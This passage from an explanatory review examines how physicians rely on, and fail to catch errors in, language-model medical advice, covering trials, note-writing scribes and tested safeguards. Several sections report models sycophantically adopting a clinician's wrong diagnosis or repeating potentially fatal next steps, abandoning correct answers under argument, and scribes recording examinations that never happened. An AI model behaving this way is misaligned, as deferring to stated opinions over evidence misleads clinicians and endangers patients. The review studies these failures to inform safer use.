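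In a better trial, researchers would show physicians a mix of right and wrong advice and attribute it at random to a language model, a senior colleague or a reference work. A control group would get no advice. All the physicians would answer alone first, so the researchers could calculate relative self-reliance, the share of initially correct answers that physicians keep when the advice is wrong. Software would record whether they opened a reference before giving a final answer.

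If bad information alone explains the errors, physicians should abandon correct answers about equally often whatever the stated source of the advice. If automation bias also contributes, they should abandon correct answers more often, or check the advice less, when they think it came from a machine. The researchers could also vary the wording from assured to hesitant to see how much tone contributes.

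A trial that resembled practice would be expensive because the errors would have to be rare. Suppose 100 physicians each received advice on six cases, and 5% of the advice was wrong. Only about 30 of their 600 decisions would involve wrong advice, or about ten for each label. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the advice offered was flawed, so 22 physicians could provide up to 66 such decisions.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that being equally suspicious of all model advice is the wrong remedy. The alternative is to check selectively, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warning signals for this purpose on 72 AI-trained physicians. How much doctors would lose by being suspicious of everything depends on how much they gain from a model's ordinary advice.

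### Trials of ordinary advice

The first of these trials used unaltered advice from GPT-4. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. They then saw GPT-4's prepared answers to two of the questions, asked it their own questions about the other two, and could change their answers.

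After physicians received GPT-4's advice, the average score rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. Both gains were about 0.7 of a question out of four. Physicians were willing to revise a decision on a chatbot's advice. But the study used a single case and had no group that reconsidered the questions without GPT-4, so a second look may account for some of the gain. The published averages also don't show how often physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

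A year later, the same research group reported a much less encouraging result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomised 50 physicians to diagnose up to six difficult cases in an hour, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the answers could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

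GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. This became the trial's best-known finding because it suggests physicians had access to better answers than the ones they gave. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have received worse suggestions, because the researchers wrote GPT-4's prompt carefully, while 29 of the 50 physicians used chatbots less than once a month or had hardly used them at all. The trial did not test either explanation, so the 16-point gap can't be attributed to distrust alone.

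Later trials have mostly found a benefit. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage the patients in five vignettes. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The gain may have been large because few doctors know rare diseases well.

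The meta-analyses published in 2026 add only limited certainty. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included ten studies from a search up to June 2025, but only two could be pooled for scores that combine diagnosis and management. Using a model raised these scores by an average of 4.9 points (confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1).

The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting would fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. This range, based on two studies, is too wide to predict the result of the next one. Two other studies measured diagnostic accuracy, and their pooled result was even less precise. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarize this review and another from the same year as showing that clinicians with a model do better on average than clinicians alone on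 several measures of diagnosis. They also report that the size of the benefit varies and that the risk of publication bias is substantial.

Improving clinicians' scores on vignettes may not improve patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, a model's assistance did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

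*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly estimating how much physicians' performance would suffer if they were equally suspicious of all model advice. The trial reused the cases from 2024 and gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The model analysed each case separately from the physician, then listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it after answering alone scored 82%. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the analysis, which the researchers used as the baseline. The model alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either assisted group.

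Because the second group answered twice, Everett and colleagues could count the cases in which the advice helped or hurt. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were a single point out of four, although a point on a grading scale is a poor measure of how the mistake would affect a patient.

In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first and 3% of the time when the model answered first. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, since the physician's answers seemed to influence the model even when it was instructed to disregard them.

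Distrust can also do harm when people check the work of a system that is better than they are. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse. The article attributes this partly to people's tendency to override advice even after learning that it is more accurate, a tendency that is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The physicians in Pakistan trusted the model too much in their three flawed cases, so a general instruction to trust it more, or less, would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

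## How clinicians detect errors and why they miss them

In the published experiments, the best sign that a model's answer is wrong is a conflict with something the clinician already knows. Clinicians often ask a model because they don't know the answer, and then they can't rely on this sign. Citations help on average, but a doctor can be persuaded to give up a right answer by a source that seems to support a wrong one. Missing information is probably the hardest error to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that it was left out.

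### Knowledge and experience

A clinician who knows the right dose can recognize a wrong one without any other cue. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested how far medical knowledge protects people from bad advice in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In their study, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI system's help.

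*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports how explanations written by a language model affected accuracy. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students followed wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did.

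Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a novice may treat the explanation itself as evidence. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

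Knowing the answer to a particular question protects clinicians from a model's error better than years in practice do. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists often went wrong after a wrong suggestion. A dermatologist with 20 years' experience may know no more than a junior doctor about how an HIV drug interacts with a sedative. In daily work, clinicians also choose what to ask a chatbot, and presumably they ask most about the subjects they know least, so an experiment that gives everyone the same questions will tend to overstate how often their knowledge protects them.

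### Citations

A doctor who doesn't know the answer can look at the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested how well this works in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, released in August 2026. They recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each one alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. CORA is a retrieval system that the researchers had built on dermatology guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, the physicians kept or changed their own. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and they got no feedback.

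Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The published counts are enough to fill in a table like the hypothetical one in the first section, though some entries have to be calculated by subtraction.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
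|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

When the physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (relative AI reliance, 64.3%). When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (relative self-reliance, 64.6%). They were not simply deferring to CORA, because relative self-reliance would then have been close to zero. But they did worse than CORA alone, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). If they had taken all of its good advice and none of its bad, their accuracy would have reached 94%.

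Physicians mostly changed their minds when they thought a source supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: physician changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician first right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

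Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 cases when no source did.

Doctors still have reason to consider citations. In the decisions with apparent support, they corrected 93 wrong answers and gave up 15 right ones, about six to one. On the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was also right more often when most of them saw support (92.9%) than when they didn't (65.8%). However, these percentages imply that CORA got about 24 of the questions wrong, and that most of the physicians saw support for about 11 of those wrong answers.

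Chanda and colleagues argue that citing a source that is on topic but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than citing no source, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a citation's apparent support may not have caused the physicians to defer. Physicians who were already partly persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously. The groups were also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 8 out of 23 runs from 17% to 53%, although chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering may itself account for part of the overall gain.

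CORA's answers in this part of the study came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers. On a larger set of questions, GPT-5 with the same retrieval method answered 93.0% correctly, so the best available systems would make fewer errors. It is unclear whether doctors would catch a larger share of those errors, since a stronger model might also choose more convincing sources.

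The procedure probably made physicians more careful than they would be at work. They had to judge every passage before they could continue, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. But the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a respected name might have made a wrong answer even more persuasive.

Exact quotations would be quicker to check than whole documents. Zhang (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, put 222 invented clinical questions to 14 models and required them to support each claim with an exact quotation from a heart or diabetes guideline. The quotations often did not support every detail of the claim. A doctor who confirms that a quotation is genuine therefore still has to check that it supports the claim, including the dose and the type of patient.

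### Tone and wording

A reader who lacks both the knowledge and the time to check a source may go by how the answer sounds. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the most direct test of tone, recruited 800 online workers rather than clinicians and did not involve medicine. Each worker read a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a described and pictured scene was acceptable. The researchers planted errors in some of the explanations and varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one.

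Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their trust ratings hardly differed across the three tones, so a confident tone seems to make people less critical without making them feel more trusting. These percentages appear to include explanations that contained no error, so the confident tone may also have prevented some false alarms.

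Whether participants noticed an error depended more on the kind of error than on the explanation's tone. They noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. When an explanation had no errors, 15.5% of participants still reported one, so 39% overestimates their ability to detect omissions.

The effect may differ in size for doctors, who know more about medicine than these participants knew about what a researcher would count as a flaw in moral reasoning. But if doctors respond in a similar way, the confident tone of most chatbot answers may discourage them from checking at all.

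### Agreement with a first impression

People also check reasoning less carefully when it reaches the conclusion they expected. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants who agreed with the model's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error in its reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). Part of this correlation may arise because noticing an error led participants to disagree with the verdict. AHRQ warns clinicians about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

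Agreement between a doctor and a model can still be good evidence if they reach their answers separately. In the CORA study, both were right in 473 decisions and both were wrong in 44, though they may have chosen different wrong answers in some of the 44. They were therefore right at least 91% of the time when they agreed, compared with 71% for the physicians' first answers overall.

None of the 44 decisions ended with the right answer, which shows how weak this cue is. A physician who has made a mistake may reconsider if the model gives the correct answer, but has little reason to if the model makes the same mistake.

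A model's agreement is much weaker evidence if the doctor has already told it what they think. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers gave models a physician's wrong answer and varied the physician's rank. A higher rank could make the models more likely to adopt the error, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted most when the researchers attributed it to a specialist in the field. A senior cardiologist who mentions both their job and their suspected diagnosis may therefore get false reassurance more often than a trainee would.

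Columbia DBMI reports that physicians in Xu's experiment deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when a language model had explained it. The researchers were surprised to see such a clear effect in experienced clinicians. The doctor's and the model's judgements stay independent only if the doctor decides first and doesn't mention that decision when asking the model.

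### Checking replies to patients

Physicians can check a model's answer against an outside source, such as a drug reference for a dose, without depending on their memory or the model's wording. The CORA study does not show how many errors such a check would catch, because the researchers told physicians not to use other resources. Physicians in the Pakistan trial could use references, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

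A doctor reviewing a drafted reply to a patient can check it against the patient's message and record. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies and edited them as they saw fit. Four drafts contained a significant error. One misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

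At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the error in the reply about the child. One physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

These figures also imply that, for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that counts edits to measure how carefully its doctors review drafts would wrongly count these cases as careful reviews.

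The simulation was small and used fictitious patients. It also had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. A doctor writing without a draft has to think about what is wrong with the child, whereas a plausible draft about a stomach bug offers an explanation before the doctor has looked for one. But a hurried doctor might have diagnosed a stomach bug anyway.

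Clinicians seem more selective in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilot programmes used few AI drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians used, down from 0.69. Clinicians probably rejected drafts with obvious flaws, though they may also have used drafts mainly for easy questions.

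The errors that remained in the used drafts were more often subtle. Some drafts failed to direct the patient to more urgent care, left out when to seek help, or omitted other possible diagnoses. A clinician has to think beyond the patient's question to catch these errors, as with the child's ketoacidosis.

### Checking notes and summaries

When an AI scribe drafts a note from a consultation, the clinician usually has to check it against memory. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) tested two commercial scribes on 11 scripts based on real consultations. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud, then reviewed the notes. They found 127 errors in 44 notes, and 88 (69%) were omissions.

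Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors to catch because clinicians have to recall what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients, whereas they only have to recognise that a false addition is wrong. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Clinicians who no longer write their own notes may therefore remember less of the consultation.

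In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians differed widely in how much they edited AI drafts of their notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians to assess a sample of their own AI-drafted notes. The physicians found an error that could cause serious harm in 19 of 356 notes (5.3%), such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. In the software vendor's data on 960 notes, physicians had left 14.9% completely unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

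If physicians left notes with serious errors unedited as often as other notes, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes (0.8%) would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true number may be lower, because a serious error gives physicians a reason to edit. It may also be higher, because the 5.3% figure for serious errors includes only those that physicians noticed when asked to look.

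In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare 565 notes from three commercial scribes with transcripts of the consultations. The models confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. A physician on the research team reviewed 21 of the confirmed failures without knowing the models' verdicts and agreed with 20.

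Taylor's 5.3% covers only serious errors, and Fox's 31.3% depends heavily on the standard of review, so the difference between them does not measure what physicians miss. When Fox and colleagues replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one, the same model confirmed 79.0% of suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Both studies counted omissions per note and got similar results, 18% in Taylor's study and 15.4% in Fox's. Physicians may therefore be able to find many omissions when they look soon after the visit, though the two studies involved different scribes and patients.

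Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without it flagged errors in 6.2%. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software flagged many that didn't matter. In another vendor's study, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of notes physicians wrote themselves, so physicians' own notes are not an error-free standard for comparison.

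Clinicians can check a summary against the original text, but they may still leave errors uncorrected. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries with software that flagged suspect sentences. They removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences. This figure is only a rough indication, because all three clinicians co-wrote the paper and the tasks came from research benchmarks.

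Direct evidence on notes is limited. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, argue that a clinician's signature protects patients only if the clinician is good at reviewing notes and actually reviews them, and that published studies establish neither. They found no study that measured the accuracy of notes that trainees sign.

### Time pressure and lost vigilance

Checking every answer takes time but helps only when an answer is wrong. If a doctor spends three minutes checking each chatbot answer and 5% of answers are wrong, finding each error takes an average of one hour. If 1% are wrong, it takes five hours. A doctor with a full waiting room therefore has a reason to stop checking, and that reason gets stronger as the chatbot becomes more accurate.

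According to AHRQ, automation bias is particularly likely under time pressure or a heavy workload. This claim comes from general research on automation, and no trial seems to have varied how much time clinicians had to check a language model's output. Correcting errors can also use up the time a model saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and warns that mistakes in AI drafts can take up doctors' time. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), a study of comments from 279 physicians, some described extensive editing of notes as a burden.

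Trainees have the least practice at finding errors and the strongest incentive to rely on these tools, because they save the most time. Raka and colleagues cite an evaluation in five academic health centres where clinicians who adopted AI scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours, while resident physicians saved 94.

Biro's team suggested that physicians in the message simulation missed errors partly because most of the drafts were fine, so their vigilance dropped. This is plausible, but the simulation didn't test it. Researchers would need to give one group a tool that often errs and another a tool that rarely does, then compare how many errors each group caught. The study would also need to run for much longer than 18 messages, since trust probably builds over weeks.

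The number of errors that get past a clinician depends on both the tool and the checking. If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong and $d$ is the share of those errors that the clinician catches, then

$$\text{errors missed per 1,000 answers} = 1000 \times e \times (1-d)$$

The detection rates in the table below are illustrative. The 35% rate is used because physicians in the message simulation caught any one error at most 35% of the time. The 65% rate is close to relative self-reliance in the CORA study, and the 95% rate represents a very careful reviewer.

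| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Missed if the clinician catches 35% | Missed if the clinician catches 65% | Missed if the clinician catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 (5%) | 32.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 (10%) | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| 200 (20%) | 130 | 70 | 10 |

The 65% column is optimistic for a doctor who often doesn't know the answer, because relative self-reliance counts only cases in which the physician was right at first. CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 decisions, and physicians ended up right in 31 of them (34%). Per 1,000 decisions, that is 125 wrong answers from CORA and 83 wrong final answers. Physicians were already wrong before the advice in about 60 of those 83 cases, and CORA's advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 23 or so.

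A more accurate tool usually reduces the number of missed errors, even if its users become less careful. For example, if the error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the detection rate drops from 65% to 35%, missed errors still fall from 35 to 13 per 1,000 answers. For the most careful clinicians, however, a small drop in detection can cancel the benefit. If a doctor catches 95% of errors and the tool's error rate halves, the number of missed errors stays the same if the detection rate slips to 90%, and rises if it falls further. For a doctor who catches only half of errors, the same improvement can't increase the number missed, even if the doctor stops checking altogether.

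## Safeguards that have been tested

A colour-coded warning beside each answer has the best evidence of any safeguard against a language model's wrong advice. In a randomised trial, physicians who saw such warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. Trials give only mixed support to the common advice that doctors form an opinion before they consult a chatbot, though it is probably sensible. Explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Nobody has measured how much training helps.

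### Warning signals

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026 by the team that ran the trial in Pakistan, reports a test of the warnings. The 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. As before, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

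The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a rating of the specific recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The 7.6-point gain had a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true effect could be small or large.

According to the trial's registry entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 also wrote the original recommendations, so it is rating its own output.

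The figures below are made up, and assume that ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%.

| Situation | Claude's confidence | Gemini's confidence | GPT's confidence | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models notice an error | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% | Red |
| Only one model notices it | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% | Orange |
| All three models share the error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

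Averaging across models can hide one model's well-founded doubt, and if all the models share an error, the signal makes that error look safer. Models can share errors because they learn from much of the same text. When Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check GPT-3.5's meningitis plan, GPT-4 praised the plan despite its dangerous timing. Oddly, a tool that is right 60% of the time would also show red less readily than one that is right 90% of the time, because the threshold for red is the tool's own accuracy.

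The signal may have worked better in the trial than it would in practice, because people had planted the errors. ChatGPT had not made those mistakes, so it and the other two models had a good chance of recognising them. ChatGPT's own mistakes are more likely to be on topics where it is unreliable, and the other models may be unreliable on those topics too.

The benefit would also be smaller where errors are rarer. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points per flawed case. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 9% of cases for GPT-5.5. At that rate, the same gain per flawed case would raise the average score by only 1.4 points.

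False alarms would also become more common. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half the answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark a real error. When 5% are wrong, 1,000 answers produce 40 correct red lights and 95 false ones, so 30% mark a real error. Doctors might then learn to ignore the light, or reject good advice because of it.

Each rating requires three extra model queries. Showing the model's general accuracy takes almost no extra computation, but the physicians saw it alongside the rating, so the trial can't show whether it would have been enough on its own.

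### Deciding before or after seeing the answer

A doctor who decides before seeing the model's answer has an independent judgement to compare with it and is less exposed to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. W. Michael Brode recommends this order in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. He argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add to one another instead of cancelling out, according to Seugling (2026) in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines* that Brode also asks developers to build software that gives doctors a chance to decide first.

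The trial by Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the model's analysis before answering with physicians who answered first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also took about a minute less per case, though this difference could be due to chance.

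This is weak evidence against having physicians decide first. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone did much better than unaided physicians, so relying on it would usually have helped. The physicians who answered first also got a less independent second opinion, because they were told to paste their answers into the chat. In a sample of those cases, the model's next steps included every step the physician listed 52% of the time, compared with 24% when the model answered first.

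Six physicians in that group did not always follow the instructions. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, which would have kept the model's opinion independent of theirs, but they were too few for a useful comparison.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI that became steadily less reliable. One group received the AI's recommendation at the start, and the other recorded its own judgement before seeing it and could then change that judgement. Bihorac reports that judging first did not improve overall accuracy. The result may not apply to chatbots, since classifying a sound is very different from following a written argument.

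Physicians in Xu's dermatology experiment deferred less to the model when they formed a judgement first. Less deference helps when the model is wrong but hurts when it is right, so the best order depends on whether the physician or the model is more likely to be right. A specialist with a routine question in their own field has more to gain from deciding first than a generalist diagnosing a very rare disease.

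### Writing down an answer without telling the model

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a model's answer changes when it is given the doctor's answer. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some versions differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

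Each model first analysed a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The list was either an expert one that contained the correct diagnosis or a misleading one that left it out and included next steps an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous.

The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average after seeing the expert list, and 5.4 points less often after seeing the misleading list. GPT-4o dropped the most with the misleading list, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The gain from the expert list is less useful than it looks, because a model could achieve it by copying a diagnosis the doctor already had.

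The models also repeated misleading next steps, including some that physicians had judged could kill a patient. The average model repeated 32% of these potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, and GPT-4o repeated 78%.

This is one way in which errors can compound. The chance that the doctor and the model both miss a diagnosis is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{doctor misses}) \times P(\text{model misses, given that the doctor does})$$

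GPT-5 without extra reasoning left out the correct diagnosis in 24.5% of runs when it worked alone and in 34.9% after it saw a misleading list of diagnoses. If a doctor missed the diagnosis in 200 of 1,000 cases, the model would also miss it in about 49 of those 200 when working alone and about 70 after seeing the doctor's list. Even 49 is probably too low, because cases that doctors misdiagnose are often hard for models too.

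Doctors who write their own answer on paper can see where it differs from the model's and whether the model changed their mind. If they type it into the chat instead, the model may change its answer to match, which would hide the disagreement.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask a model that conforms easily for its own list of diagnoses before giving it theirs. A doctor can follow both this and Brode's advice by deciding first but keeping the answer out of the chat. The CORA study came close to testing this combination, because CORA's answers did not depend on the physicians' own. Accuracy rose, but all the physicians worked in the same order, so the study can't show whether the order helped.

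When doctors have to share an opinion, for example because they want the model to criticise a plan, expressing doubt helps. When the researchers put "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the misleading list, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis about as often as it did without the list. Expert reasoning was just as helpful with the sentence added. However, the sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these steps without any safeguard, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the three wordings that the researchers tried. The percentages imply only about 27 such steps, so the apparent increase may be chance.

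Arguing with a model is an unreliable way to check its diagnosis. GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when someone argued for it, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis in 94% of runs, up from 54%, but accepted a valid correction in only 26%, down from 86%.

These experiments were simulations in which no physician acted on the answers. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may respond differently. The models already differed so much in 2026 that a hospital would need to test its own model.

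### Training

In Pakistan, wrong advice from a model still lowered clinicians' scores after 20 hours of training meant to teach them where models fail and how to check their answers.

A shorter lesson did not prevent the problem either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. The students still showed automation bias when GPT-4o's suggestions conflicted with clinical reasoning, according to UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026). Second-year students know little clinical medicine, so they may have been unable to reject a bad suggestion even if they understood the tool well.

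Students may learn more from a chatbot that asks questions than from one that gives answers. Bihorac describes an experiment with fourth-year medical students in China. One chatbot answered on request, and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning chatbot, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

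The analysis covered only 389 of the 496 students who entered the trial, and it tested them on only one case. The trial also measured what students had learned, which may not help them recognise wrong advice. But knowledge of the subject is the best protection against a model's errors, so better teaching could help indirectly.

### Explanations

An explanation should let a clinician reject advice that rests on bad reasoning. The largest test, by Jabbour and colleagues, predates current tools and used an AI that read chest X-rays. In it, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used, the loss was still about nine points, AuntMinnieEurope reports. According to Healthcare Dive, the explanations did not significantly help clinicians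 resist the biased model.

A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area the software used, but not why it reached its conclusion. A language model can give an argument in words, so the reader has more to check. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) showed physicians the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and asked them to rank its final answer against others. The physicians rejected the reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained hallucinations, and in 49 of those they did not rank o3's answer first. When they preferred o3's reasoning, they ranked its answer first 58% of the time.

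Physicians can evidently use a model's written reasoning to reject an answer, but they still trusted some incorrect answers and distrusted some correct ones. A model can reason badly and reach the right answer, or give a plausible argument for the wrong one. Explanations also take time to read, and citations can raise trust in wrong answers.

### Tools that abstain or show uncertainty

A tool that withholds doubtful answers would spare clinicians from having to spot them. Tests so far show that withholding answers can remove errors from a model's output, but no trial seems to have tested whether clinicians then make better decisions.

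Lopez and colleagues tested a partial form of abstention. They ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and ten of the 21 models no longer repeated any. But the method can't remove an error that a model makes in most runs, and GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

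Running a model 20 times costs about 20 times as much as running it once. The filter also removed some good advice, keeping an average of 73.1% of the helpful steps the expert had suggested. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, so deleting useful steps could be dangerous. In this experiment the clinician had already thought of the steps the filter deleted, and nobody knows how many useful steps it would remove if the model had suggested them.

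A tool also has to abstain on the right questions. In the triage test, OpenEvidence never declined to rate an emergency, even when it underrated one. If users assume that a tool declines whenever it is unsure, its refusal to answer some questions may make its errors on others more convincing.

Expressing uncertainty in the wording is easier to implement. In one experiment, hedged explanations led online workers to report more errors than confident explanations did, but none of the participants were clinicians. Of the uncertainty displays covered here, only the traffic light has been tested in physicians in a randomised experiment.

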